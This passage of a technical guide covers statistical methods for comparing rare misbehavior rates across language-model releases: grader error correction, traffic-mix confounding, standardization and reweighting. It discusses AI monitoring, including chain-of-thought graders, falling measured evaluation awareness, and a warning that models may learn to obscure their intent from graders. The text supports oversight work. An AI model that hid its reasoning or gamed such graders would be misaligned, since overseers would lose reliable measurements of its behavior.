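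In the running example, the correction gives (11 − 10)/1, or one per million, which is right. But the developer has to estimate f, and a 10% error in f is as large as the true rate. A calibration set of 10,000 harmless turns will contain no false positives about 90% of the time, which leaves the corrected rate at 11 per million. If the set contains one false positive, the estimate of f is 100 per million and the corrected rate is −89 per million. Estimating f well enough to get the true rate to within half an event per million would take more than 150 million turns that people had verified as harmless.

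Lee and colleagues also work out when a calibrated grader beats using the same number of human labels on a random sample of traffic. For a grader that misses nothing, their condition is that f is no higher than about the true rate. Pinterest applies the correction only once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, because below that the correction hardly matters. The correction is therefore both worth making and stable only in a fairly narrow range of f. A behavior that occurs once per million, measured by a grader with 10 false positives per million, is far outside that range.

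If both versions have the same false-positive rate f, it cancels out of the difference between their flagged rates but not out of their ratio. With flags at 11 and 12 per million turns, the estimated ratio of true rates is 1.5 if the developer estimates f at 9 per million and 3 if the estimate is 10.5. Subtracting f also doesn't recover any statistical power, because it removes the expected number of false positives without identifying which flags are false. The chance variation in false positives remains, so the test still needs 142 million turns.

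### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's flagged rate on all traffic and subtracts the grader's average error on a random sample that people have labeled. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A variant, PPI++, adjusts the weight of the grader's labels so that a poor grader has little influence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples.

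Their variance formulas also show that this helps little at a rate of one in a million. In the running example, with unlimited graded traffic, basic PPI has about ten times the variance of using the human labels alone. PPI++ has less variance than the human labels alone, but only by 9% for the old version and 17% for the version with the doubled rate. A developer would still need people to label more than 15 million random turns per version.

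PPI++ is useful when the behavior is common and the grader is decent. If a behavior occurs in 0.3% of turns, and the grader catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, PPI++ reduces the variance by up to 66%, so one human label can be as informative as nearly three without the grader. For rare behaviors, it is better to label the flagged turns and a weighted sample of suspicious unflagged turns.

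### Errors that differ between versions

The comparison so far assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both versions. If the error rates differ, the comparison can show a change that never happened or hide a real one. Suppose the true rate stays at one per million, but the new version's writing style raises false positives from 10 to 12 per million. Flags rise from about 11 to about 13 per million, which is more than a real doubling would add. Reviewing the flags fixes this by removing the false positives, but it can't recover events the grader missed. If the true rate doubles to two per million while sensitivity falls from 80% on the old version to 40% on the new one, reviewers confirm 0.8 events per million for each version, and the comparison shows no change.

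Reusing one calibration set for both versions reduces the cost of human labeling. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen allows this even if the versions have different true rates, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They also show that PPI becomes biased when the labeled sample has a different true rate from the traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests shared calibration when the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ between models. Judge models graded answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction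 right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, for each model, along with the difference between the two. A large difference is a reason not to share calibration between the models, but a small one does little to show that sharing is safe. On math questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration still produced a confident estimate of an 8.9-point gap between models that were practically tied. J is also a poor guide for rare behaviors. The grader in the running example has a J of 0.99999, although 10 of every 11 flags it raises on the old version are false. For rare behaviors, it is more informative to report the share of flags that reviewers confirm for each version.

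A grader's errors also depend on what users ask. When Mohl and colleagues scanned transcripts for leaked answers, their scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript from a hacking benchmark, probably because the task involves looking for hidden information. Williams and colleagues used a detector to label conversations as real traffic or tests. The real conversations it mislabeled as tests came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The start of a school term could therefore raise the number of conversations labeled as tests even if the model hasn't changed.

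Reasoning that is harder to read is a more serious problem because it changes how many cases the graders miss. For behaviors such as lying about tools, OpenAI's graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Without it, they can't count fabricated facts (claims that the reasoning indicates are untrue) or evaluation awareness (remarks in the reasoning about being in an evaluation). The measured rate of evaluation awareness fell from 10.3 per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 to 2.2 under GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have suspected a test less often, or it may have just written the suspicion down less often, and the rates alone don't show which.

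Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip steps or learn to obscure their intent. The researchers also hid the chain of thought from the graders when forecasting production rates from public chat data. The average forecast was off by a factor of 3.1 when the graders couldn't see the chain of thought and 2.5 when they could, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about averages, though Williams and colleagues expect the reasoning to matter more in some categories than in others. Grading both model versions with and without the chain of thought would at least show whether a measured change depends on it.

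### Freezing, regrading and blind review

Updating the grader can change the measured rate of a behavior even when the model's actual rate stays the same. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, compared OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 as judges of problematic conversations and found that the more capable ones performed better, mainly because they missed fewer problems. If a developer upgrades the grader on release day and its sensitivity rises from 50% to 80%, confirmed events rise by 60% with no change in the model's behavior.

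The simplest protection is to freeze the grader's underlying model, prompt, settings and threshold until the comparison is over. Williams and colleagues froze their grader prompts before measuring production traffic. A company that uses another provider's model as its grader may not be able to freeze the model, since the provider can change or withdraw it. Dobi and colleagues pin model versions where possible, test every update against expert-labeled examples, and periodically relabel old content so that measurements stay comparable over time.

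Williams and colleagues used recomputed GPT-5 scores on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. On these prompts, the share of unsafe responses in the hate category rose from 11.7% for GPT-5 to 15.9% for GPT-5.1, and a change of grader should no longer explain any of that rise. A developer can regrade production traffic only if it kept the old responses, along with the reasoning if the grader uses it. Running both graders on the same stored responses also measures the effect of the grader upgrade directly, because nothing else differs.

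Reviewers can bias the comparison if they know which version wrote a response. For example, two equally good versions might each have 18 real events and 180 false flags in 18 million turns. If reviewers expect the new version to be worse and wrongly confirm 10% of its false flags, but only 5% of the old version's, they will count 36 events for the new version and 27 for the old. The developer should remove version names and shuffle the flags together, although a distinctive style may still reveal the version. Hiding the grader's verdict and mixing in some unflagged turns also helps. In Mohl and colleagues' study, reviewers could see the scanners' output while they graded the test transcripts, which may have made their labels more likely to agree with it.

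If the grader misses more of the new version's events, freezing the grader or blinding the reviewers will not reveal it. One check is to rewrite confirmed bad responses from the old version in the new version's style and compare how many originals and rewrites the grader catches. With 100 originals and 100 rewrites, this would detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% nearly nine times out of ten. Mohl and colleagues also created artificial violations because real ones were scarce, but used them only to develop their scanners and left them out of the reported performance figures. Artificial events may be easier to spot than real ones, so this check is better for detecting a drop in the grader's sensitivity between versions than for measuring its sensitivity on either one.

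## How a changed traffic mix can hide or reverse a change

Even with ample traffic and an error-free grader, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion from the crude rate, which is the overall rate with no adjustment for mix. The crude rate is the sum of w × r over all strata, so a change in traffic shares can move it in the opposite direction from every stratum rate.

Consider an invented product with two strata: ordinary chat, and agentic work, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task.

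| Stratum | Old share | Old rate per million turns | New share | New rate per million turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 0.5 | 75% | 0.4 |
| Agentic work | 10% | 10 | 25% | 8 |
| All traffic | 100% | 1.45 | 100% | 2.30 |

The new version's rate is 20% lower in both chat and agentic work, but its crude rate across all traffic is 59% higher. This is because agentic work has 20 times the rate of chat, and its share of traffic grew from 10% to 25%.

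More traffic makes this problem worse. With 18 million turns per version, the expected counts are about 26 and 41, and a one-sided 5% test on the crude rates would raise an alarm more than half the time. With 36 million turns per version, that rises to about 80%. The alarm correctly reflects a difference in the crude rates, but a developer who concludes from it that the model got worse would roll back the safer version.

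Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) reports that Simpson and two earlier statisticians described associations that disappear when groups are combined. Cohen and Nagel noted a full reversal in 1934, and Blyth called it a paradox in 1972. The best-known real case comes from a 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell. The university had admitted 44% of the men who applied but about a third of the women. The gap largely disappeared within individual departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

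A changed mix can also hide a change in behavior completely. If the agentic share had risen only to 13.8%, the same 20% improvement would have left the crude rate at 1.45. A version that doubled the rate in both strata would also have a crude rate of 1.45 if the agentic share fell from 10% to 2.4%. The share could fall this much if the developer moved most agentic users to a separate product and kept sampling only the original one.

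### Splitting the change into mix and behavior

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two crude rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates themselves. Applied to two model versions, the parts are

mix component = Σ (w_new − w_old) × (r_old + r_new)/2

behavior component = Σ (r_new − r_old) × (w_old + w_new)/2

The first formula multiplies each change in share by the average of the two versions' rates. The second multiplies each change in rate by the average of the two shares. The components always add up to the full difference between the crude rates.

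In the example, the agentic share rose by 0.15 at an average agentic rate of 9, which contributes +1.35. The chat share fell by 0.15 at an average chat rate of 0.45, which contributes −0.07. The mix component is therefore +1.28 events per million turns. The agentic rate fell by 2 at an average share of 0.175, and the chat rate fell by 0.1 at an average share of 0.825, so the behavior component is −0.43. The two components add up to the observed rise of 0.85.

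Averaging the two mixes is a convention. The improvement in behavior lowers the crude rate by 0.29 per million turns at the old mix and by 0.58 at the new mix, because the new mix has more agentic work. Kitagawa's figure is the midpoint. A developer who prefers ratios can instead apply the old rates to the new mix, which gives 2.875 per million. The change in mix alone would thus have multiplied the crude rate by 1.98, and the improvement in behavior then multiplied it by 0.8, for an overall ratio of 1.59.

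Neither calculation can separate a change in mix from a change in behavior within a stratum. Suppose the old version's agentic traffic was 80% coding, at 5 events per million turns, and 20% work in a web browser, at 30 per million, for an average of 10. If browser work fell to 12% of agentic traffic and neither rate changed, the average would fall to 8. The entire apparent improvement in the table's agentic rate would then come from a change in mix, although the decomposition would attribute it to behavior.

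Anthropic (2026) published a similar split in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The report used a five-point scale to rate how much users left to the model's judgment. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the gap came from users delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. This example compares products, but a crude difference between two model versions can be split the same way.

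### Why rare behaviors are especially exposed

In the example, agentic work accounts for 10% of the old version's turns but 69% of its events. The crude rate therefore depends mainly on a small part of the traffic, and a change in that part's share can affect the rate more than a real change in the model does.

A shift in traffic mix affects common behaviors less because their rates cannot differ by as large a factor between strata. If a behavior occurs in 30% of chat turns, its agentic rate can be at most 3.3 times as high, since no rate can exceed 100%. For a behavior that occurs in 5% of chat turns and 10% of agentic turns, moving the agentic share from 10% to 25% raises the crude rate by only 14%. For a rare behavior with rates of 0.5 and 10 per million, the same shift nearly doubles the crude rate.

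Rates can differ between strata by far more than a factor of 20. Suppose a behavior occurs 1,000 times per million turns when users ask an agent to change a live database, and never occurs elsewhere. If these requests make up 0.1% of traffic, the crude rate is one per million. If their share grows to 0.2%, the crude rate doubles, but a dashboard that rounds traffic shares to the nearest percent would show no change in the mix.

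Once the developer has defined such a stratum, its share of traffic is easy to measure. Detecting a doubling of the share from one turn in 1,000 takes about 18,000 turns per version, while by the same formula, detecting a doubling from one event per million turns takes about 18 million. Choosing which stratum to define is harder. The developer can start with the old version's confirmed events, which show where the behavior has occurred so far.

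If the stratum rates stay fixed, the crude rate cannot grow by a larger factor than the fastest-growing stratum's share did. In the chat and agentic example, the agentic share grew 2.5-fold, so the shift in mix could have multiplied the crude rate by at most 2.5. If no stratum's share has doubled, a shift between strata cannot explain a doubled crude rate, although a shift between finer groups within them still could.

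### When the stratified answer is the right one

The example seems paradoxical because a model that is safer in both chat and agentic work should be safer overall. Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem supports this intuition by showing that an action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup must also raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. The crude rate could move the other way only because the two versions served different mixes of traffic.

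Whether to trust the stratified comparison depends on why the traffic mixes differ, which cannot be determined from the numbers alone. As Pearl recounts, Lindley and Novick showed in 1981 that the same data can justify opposite decisions, depending on how the data were generated.

The chat and agentic table can illustrate this if its two categories are relabeled as short and long tasks. Suppose users bring the same tasks to both versions of an agent, and the developer sorts finished tasks into short (fewer than 20 tool calls) and long. The old version finishes 90% of tasks in fewer than 20 calls and the new version only 75%. The rates are those in the table, but per million tasks, so they fall by 20% among both short and long tasks while the crude rate rises by 59%. This time the crude comparison is right, because the same work now produces 59% more bad events.

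This breakdown of the tasks would produce exactly those numbers:

| Tasks | Share under both versions | Old version, events per million tasks | New version, events per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 0.4 (short) | 0.4 (short) |
| Medium | 15% | 1.0 (short) | 6.7 (long) |
| Hard | 10% | 10 (long) | 10 (long) |

The new version is no better at any task and almost seven times worse at the medium ones, where it now makes many more tool calls. The extra calls move the medium tasks from the short stratum to the long one. This lowers the short stratum's average. It also lowers the long stratum's average, because even at 6.7 per million the medium tasks are less risky than the hard ones. The new version therefore appears to have improved in both strata.

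Pearl's back-door criterion distinguishes the two cases using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Paths that follow the arrows forward from the version to the behavior carry the version's real effect, while paths between them that begin with an arrow pointing into the version carry misleading associations. A variable is suitable for stratifying if the version does not affect it and holding it fixed blocks every path that carries these associations.

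When one version replaces another, the date determines which version answers and also affects what people ask. The behavior's rate can therefore differ between versions because the mix of tasks changed. Stratifying by type of task corrects for this, but it doesn't correct for a system prompt that was revised over the same period.

When several models are available at once, the type of task can influence which one responds. In the June data, Opus, the most capable class of Claude model in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Suppose a sample held as many Claude Code sessions as chat and Cowork conversations, and every model had 10 events per million Claude Code sessions and 0.5 per million chat and Cowork conversations. Opus would show a crude rate of about 8.5 per million and the other models about 3.7, even though all of them behave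 identically.

The criterion sorts the obvious candidates as follows:

| Possible stratum | Does the version affect it? | Use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product, account type, language | No, if the user chose it before the conversation | Yes |
| Day of the week or hour of the first message | No | Yes |
| Task type, judged from the user's first message | No | Yes |
| Task type, judged from the whole transcript | Yes, because the transcript includes the version's replies | Only for description |
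| Conversation length or number of tool calls | Yes | No |
| Whether the user rated or complained about a reply | Yes | No |

It is safer to define strata by the first message of a conversation than by the latest one. By the tenth turn, the model version has written nine replies, which have influenced what the user asks next. Anthropic's labels for types of output are also unsuitable for defining strata, because the same request moves to another stratum if the new version answers with a script where the old one would have explained the steps.

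Pearl also shows that stratifying by a variable can introduce bias even when the variable is fixed in advance. Suppose that users join a feedback program either because they are enthusiastic or because they have had trouble with the product. Enthusiastic users also switch to new versions early, and users who have had trouble are more likely to trigger the behavior. Even if enthusiasm and trouble are unrelated among users in general, they become negatively related within the program, because a member who lacks one reason for joining probably has the other. Among members, the new version would therefore have a smaller share of users who have had trouble than the old version, and would look better than it is.

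A release can also change what people ask for. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the multimedia share of ChatGPT messages rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image model in April 2026. In such a case, the type of each request is fixed before the model responds, but it is partly an effect of the release. The condition in the sure-thing theorem then fails. The crude comparison measures the change that actually occurred, while the stratified comparison measures the change at a fixed mix.

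### How far traffic and rates move in practice

Published usage data show large shifts in the traffic mix over periods as short as those between releases. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of messages from consumer accounts and estimated that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but non-work messages grew eightfold. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work share kept declining through December 2025.

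Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift came from changes within existing groups of users rather than the arrival of new ones, so a developer cannot hold the mix fixed just by following the same accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) similarly shows that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The user population is also changing, and more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

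Anthropic (2026) found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework shrank from 19% to 12%. It attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and notes that new signups brought in more casual users. The February sample covered the week in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison of behavior before and after that release would have included some of this shift. Such shifts can also change direction, as Anthropic's September 2025 report had found educational use rising.

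Traffic can also move between products. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in Anthropic's API traffic, as coding moved into Claude Code. A behavior linked to coding could become rarer on Claude.ai and more common in the API without any change in the model.

Shifts between broad categories, such as work and non-work use, are usually too small to double a crude rate. The non-work share of ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 1.38 in a year, so this shift could have raised a crude rate by at most 38%. The personal share of Claude.ai use grew by a factor of 1.2 between November and February. For a crude rate to double, a narrower kind of traffic would have to grow much faster, and there is little published data on the narrow strata that matter most for agents. The dataset behind OpenAI's *Signals individual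 data* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI notes that the dataset probably underrepresents technical use.

Some narrow shifts happen within days. In Anthropic's June data, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use of chat and Cowork also rises each weekend, from about 35% of conversations to just under 50%, with more requests for emotional support and medical information. If a harmful behavior occurred only in personal conversations, its crude rate would be about 40% higher on a weekend. A developer who releases a version on Friday and compares its first two days with the preceding weekdays could mistake that increase for a change in the model. Comparing whole weeks removes the weekend effect, but not the effect of a deadline or a school holiday.

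In weekly measurements of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI found that the median variation within one deployment exceeded the median change between consecutive deployments. Williams and colleagues excluded weeks with unusually small samples. A typical change at release was therefore no larger than the variation the developer would have seen without a new model. Above the 75th percentile, however, changes between deployments were larger than variation within one.

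Besides changes in traffic and system prompts, chance may explain much of the variation within deployments, because the weekly samples were small. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 over roughly 14 weeks. If the weekly rates were calculated from these conversations, spread evenly, each week had about 14,000. A category with a rate of 25 per 100,000, close to the median for GPT-5.4, would then average about 3.6 events a week. Chance alone would typically make the highest weekly count about seven and the lowest about one.

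A replay experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of changed conversations more directly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations recorded under GPT-5.2 and conversations from its own deployment, in the same simulated environment. In the category with the largest gap, the two estimated rates differed by a factor of about 2.5, even though GPT-5.4 wrote all the graded responses. That is a larger difference than a doubling of the model's rate would produce. Some of it may come from the earlier replies in the conversations, which two different versions wrote, rather than from users. Chance has probably exaggerated it too, because it is the largest of 20 estimated gaps, several of them based on few events.

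## Comparing like with like by stratifying and reweighting

When a developer has only recorded traffic, the simplest way to correct for a changed mix is to compare the versions within each stratum and then combine the results. Suppose each version of the invented chat and agentic product handles 20 million turns, and the counts match the true rates exactly.

| Stratum | Old version, turns | Old version, events | New version, turns | New version, events |
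|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 18 million | 9 | 15 million | 6 |
| Agentic work | 2 million | 20 | 5 million | 40 |
| All traffic | 20 million | 29 | 20 million | 46 |

The crude ratio is 46/29, or about 1.59, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.5. A one-sided 5% test on the totals would indicate an increase, although the new version's rate is 20% lower in both strata.

### Standardizing to a chosen mix

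Direct standardization estimates how often each version would misbehave on one particular traffic mix. The developer chooses a share W for each stratum and computes

standardized rate = Σ W × d/n

where d and n are a version's events and turns in that stratum. On the old mix, the new version's standardized rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.16 per million turns. The old version's is 1.45, so the ratio is 0.80, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.31. The ratio on the new mix is also 0.80, but only because both strata improved by the same proportion.

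Direct standardization works even if the versions differ more in some strata than in others, but it needs a usable rate in every stratum. The variance of a standardized rate is Σ W² × d/n², where W is a stratum's share of the chosen mix, d is the number of turns showing the behavior, and n is the number of turns observed. A stratum with a large share and few observed turns can therefore account for most of the variance. IARC's *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a textbook chapter by Breslow and Day, gives an extreme example with made-up data. A group with 20 deaths includes only one person over 85, who dies. The group's standardized death rate is 1.24 times that of the general population, but it would have been 0.78 times if that person had survived.

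The chapter also recommends using a published standard population rather than devising one for each study, so that results stay comparable. A developer can likewise standardize each release's rate to the same reference traffic mix and track the rates in one series.

### Observed and expected events

Indirect standardization compares the new version's event count with the number the old version would have produced on the same traffic. At the old rates, the new version's 15 million chat turns and 5 million agentic turns would have produced 7.5 + 50 = 57.5 events. The observed count is 46, or 0.80 times that number.

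This method needs only the total number of new events, which helps if privacy rules separate flagged events from the account or product they came from. It is also less sensitive to tiny strata. In the textbook example, the same single death changes the ratio of observed to expected deaths only from 0.87 to 0.91.

The usual interval for this ratio treats the expected count as known, which here gives an interval of 0.60 to 1.07. But the expected count of 57.5 is estimated from 29 events in the old version's traffic, and with that uncertainty included, the interval widens to 0.49 to 1.30. Treating the expected count as known is safe only when the old version has far more traffic than the new one, as it does during a canary release.

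Ratios of observed to expected events are also not comparable between versions, because each uses its own version's traffic mix. IARC shows this with two groups. The first has 0.5 times the expected deaths among the young and 2 times among the old. The second has 0.67 and 3 times, so it does worse at both ages. Yet the overall ratio is 1.70 for the first group and 1.44 for the second, because the first group is mostly old. A dashboard that compares every release with the same earlier baseline could rank two releases wrongly for the same reason.

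Some teams may calculate the expected rates from both versions' combined logs. This pulls the result toward no change, because the expected rates then include the new version's own events. IARC's chapter *Comparisons Among Exposure Groups* gives an example in which the rate doubles in both strata, but using combined data for the expected rates yields a ratio of only 1.48.

### The Mantel-Haenszel rate ratio

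If the rate changed by the same factor in every stratum, the Mantel-Haenszel method estimates that factor. With d₀ and n₀ for the old version's events and turns in a stratum, d₁ and n₁ for the new version's, and N = n₀ + n₁, the ratio is

R = Σ (d₁n₀/N) / Σ (d₀n₁/N)

In the example, the numerator is 6 × 18/33 + 40 × 2/7 = 14.70, the denominator is 9 × 15/33 + 20 × 5/7 = 18.38, and the ratio is 0.80.

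SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*, the documentation for a statistics program, shows that this is direct standardization with weights of n₀n₁/N. Here the weights amount to a mix of 85% chat and 15% agentic work, which lies between the two real mixes. The weights keep the estimate stable by giving the most influence to strata where both versions have plenty of turns, but the estimate then describes a mix that no users produced.

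The variance of the logarithm of R is approximately

V = Σ (D × n₀n₁/N²) / [Σ (d₁n₀/N) × Σ (d₀n₁/N)]

where D is the number of events in the stratum under both versions. The example gives 15.96/(14.70 × 18.38) = 0.059, a standard error of 0.243 and a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 1.29.

The adjustment removed the false alarm but did not show that the new version is better. The interval includes both a halving of the rate and a 29% rise. By the same variance formula, a one-sided 5% test would need almost 150 million turns per version to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 20% improvement.

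Mantel-Haenszel also works well with many small strata. A common alternative, weighted least squares, estimates the ratio in each stratum and averages the results by precision, but a stratum with no events from the old version has no finite ratio. Mantel-Haenszel avoids this problem by adding up the numerators and denominators before dividing. Greenland and Robins (1985) proved that its estimate approaches the true ratio as the number of strata grows, even if each holds very little data, while weighted least squares remains biased. *Estimation of a Common Effect Parameter from Follow-Up Data* applies Mantel-Haenszel to 311 pairs of twins, treating each pair as a stratum, because standardization would need large strata.

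### An exact test for a handful of events

The normal approximation behind the Mantel-Haenszel interval is unreliable when there are very few events, but the conditional test for two counts also works with several strata. If neither rate changed, each chat event came from the new version with probability 15/33 and each agentic event with probability 5/7. Given the 15 chat events and 60 agentic events, the new version's total is the sum of two binomial counts, whose distribution a computer can calculate exactly. The expected total is 49.7, and a total of 46 or lower would occur about 21% of the time, so this test does not establish an improvement either.

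The difference from a crude test is clearest with tiny counts. Suppose that a more severe behavior occurred five times in the same traffic, always under the new version. A crude test at equal exposure gives a p-value of 1/2⁵, or 3.1%, and raises an alarm. The stratified p-value depends on where the events occurred:

- Five in chat: (15/33)⁵, or 1.9%
- Two in chat and three in agentic work: (15/33)² × (5/7)³, or 7.5%
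- Five in agentic work: (5/7)⁵, or 19%

Five agentic events are weaker evidence because the new version handled most of the agentic traffic.

The p-value assumes only that events are independent and that neither stratum's rate changed. A confidence interval for the ratio also assumes that the ratio is the same in every stratum. Stata, another statistics program, has an exact Poisson regression that conditions on each stratum's event count in this way.

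Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández (2015), in *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, discuss Birch's equivalent test for yes-or-no outcomes. They point out that its overall result, like that of the Mantel-Haenszel test, can conflict with tests of the individual strata. For example, suppose that the two versions have equal exposure in each stratum, and that all eight events in one stratum came from the new version and all eight in the other came from the old. Each stratum alone is strong evidence of a change, but the overall test shows no sign of one because each version has eight events in total.

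### Reweighting individual prompts

A developer may have recorded far more details about each prompt than a few strata can represent. Reweighting uses these details to weight each old turn so that the old traffic as a whole resembles the new. The correct weight is the frequency of that kind of prompt in the new period divided by its frequency in the old one.

A classifier can estimate this ratio. The developer combines prompts from the two periods and trains the classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that prompt x came from the new version's period. Bayes' rule then gives the weight

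w(x) = (m_old/m_new) × π(x)/(1 − π(x))

where m_old and m_new are the numbers of training prompts from each period. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out this procedure. It trains several classifiers, each on data that exclude the prompts it will weight, so that no classifier scores prompts it has already seen.

If the classifier's only feature is whether a prompt is chat or agentic, it estimates π as 15/33 for chat and 5/7 for agentic, which gives weights of 0.83 and 2.5. The weighted count of the 29 old events is then 9 × 0.83 + 20 × 2.5 = 57.5, the same expected count that indirect standardization gave. With more features, reweighting makes the same adjustment over much finer strata.

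The method assumes covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. Here, the old version must behave the same way on a given kind of prompt in both periods. A revised system prompt would break this assumption.

The weights are very sensitive to probabilities near 1. With equal numbers of training prompts, a π of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a π of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. A more accurate classifier can make the comparison worse. If its inputs include timestamps or names from that week's news, it will separate the periods almost perfectly and produce very large weights for reasons unrelated to the behavior. The developer should use only inputs that are fixed before the model responds and that could plausibly affect the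 behavior.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce precision. The standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size that Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as the weighted sample, under certain assumptions. Regression adjustments also weight observations implicitly. In an example from *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021), the effective size of one group is 48% of its actual size.

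In the running example, reweighting the 20 million old turns gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 8.8 million turns drawn from the new mix, a loss of about 56%. The formula gives 16 million, which understates the loss at 20%. The old version would produce 46 events on average in 16 million turns of the new mix, but the reweighted estimate is only as precise as one from about 25 events (applying Kish's formula to the events alone). The old version would average that many in about 8.8 million turns of the new mix.

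Kish's formula overstates the precision because the heavier weights fall on agentic work, where most of the events are. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for correcting biased samples, states that the formula assumes no correlation between weights and outcome. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the quantity being estimated can cause substantial error. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula relies on so many approximations that it is hard to consider it reasonable. For a rare behavior, the developer should therefore calculate the effective number of events as well as the effective number of turns.

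A single event can dominate the estimate even when the effective sample size in turns is large. Suppose 2,000 of the 20 million old turns belong to a kind of request that became 50 times as common, so each has a weight of 50. The other turns have weights just below 1, and the effective sample size is still 16 million turns. If one of the 29 old events falls among those 2,000 turns, it supplies 64% of the weighted count of 77.9, and the effective number of events is 2.4. The estimated rate is then 3.9 per million turns, compared with 1.4 if that event had fallen elsewhere.

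*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a more conservative measure, one divided by the largest normalized weight. Applied to these events, it gives 1.6.

### Limiting the largest weights

The simplest way to stabilize the estimate is to trim the weights at a maximum. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes two smoother options. Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, and relative weighting replaces the old frequency in the denominator with a blend of the old and new frequencies. The table shows calculated results for the example with one heavily weighted event.

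| Weights | Estimated old rate on the new mix, per million turns | Effective number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Trimmed at 10 | 1.9 | 11 |
| Flattened with a power of 0.5 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Relative, with 10% new traffic in the blend | 1.8 | 13 |
| None | 1.45 | 29 |

All three remedies gain stability by treating the fast-growing requests as if they had grown less. This introduces bias if those requests are risky. Suppose the old version's true rate on them is 200 per million. They make up 0.5% of the new traffic, so they should contribute 1.0 per million to the old version's rate on the new mix. Full weights give the right contribution on average, but the 2,000 old turns contain no event about two thirds of the time, and each event adds 2.5 per million. Trimming at 10 reduces the amount each event adds to 0.5 per million, but it also reduces the average contribution from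 1.0 to 0.2. The old version then looks safer than it was, which makes the new version look worse by comparison.

The developer should choose the limit before seeing the events. Otherwise, it is too easy to find a limit that gives the preferred answer.

Doubly robust estimates add a second model, m(x), which predicts how often the old version shows the behavior on prompt x. The estimate is the average of m(x) over the new prompts, plus the average of w(x) × (y − m(x)) over the old turns, where y is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 otherwise. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) develops an estimator of this kind for regression, designed to tolerate errors in the estimated weights.

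This protection helps less with rare behaviors. The developer would have only 29 events on which to train the second model. Even a perfect model would barely reduce the variance, because a prediction of 200 per million changes the contribution of the heavy event from 50 to 49.99. The predictions can restore much of what trimming removed, but only if they are accurate for the requests on which the old version has the least data.

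### Choosing the strata

A variable is worth stratifying by if it affects the behavior and its distribution differs between the versions. IARC advises choosing these variables based on prior knowledge of causes, and considers their statistical significance in the data secondary or even irrelevant. With so few events, an important variable could easily fail a significance test.

| Variable | Why it matters | Main difficulty |
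|---|---|---|
| Product | Products differ in system prompts, tools and tasks | A product launched with the new version has no old traffic |
| User tier | Free and paying users bring different work | If only paying users get the new version at first, free users have no counterpart |
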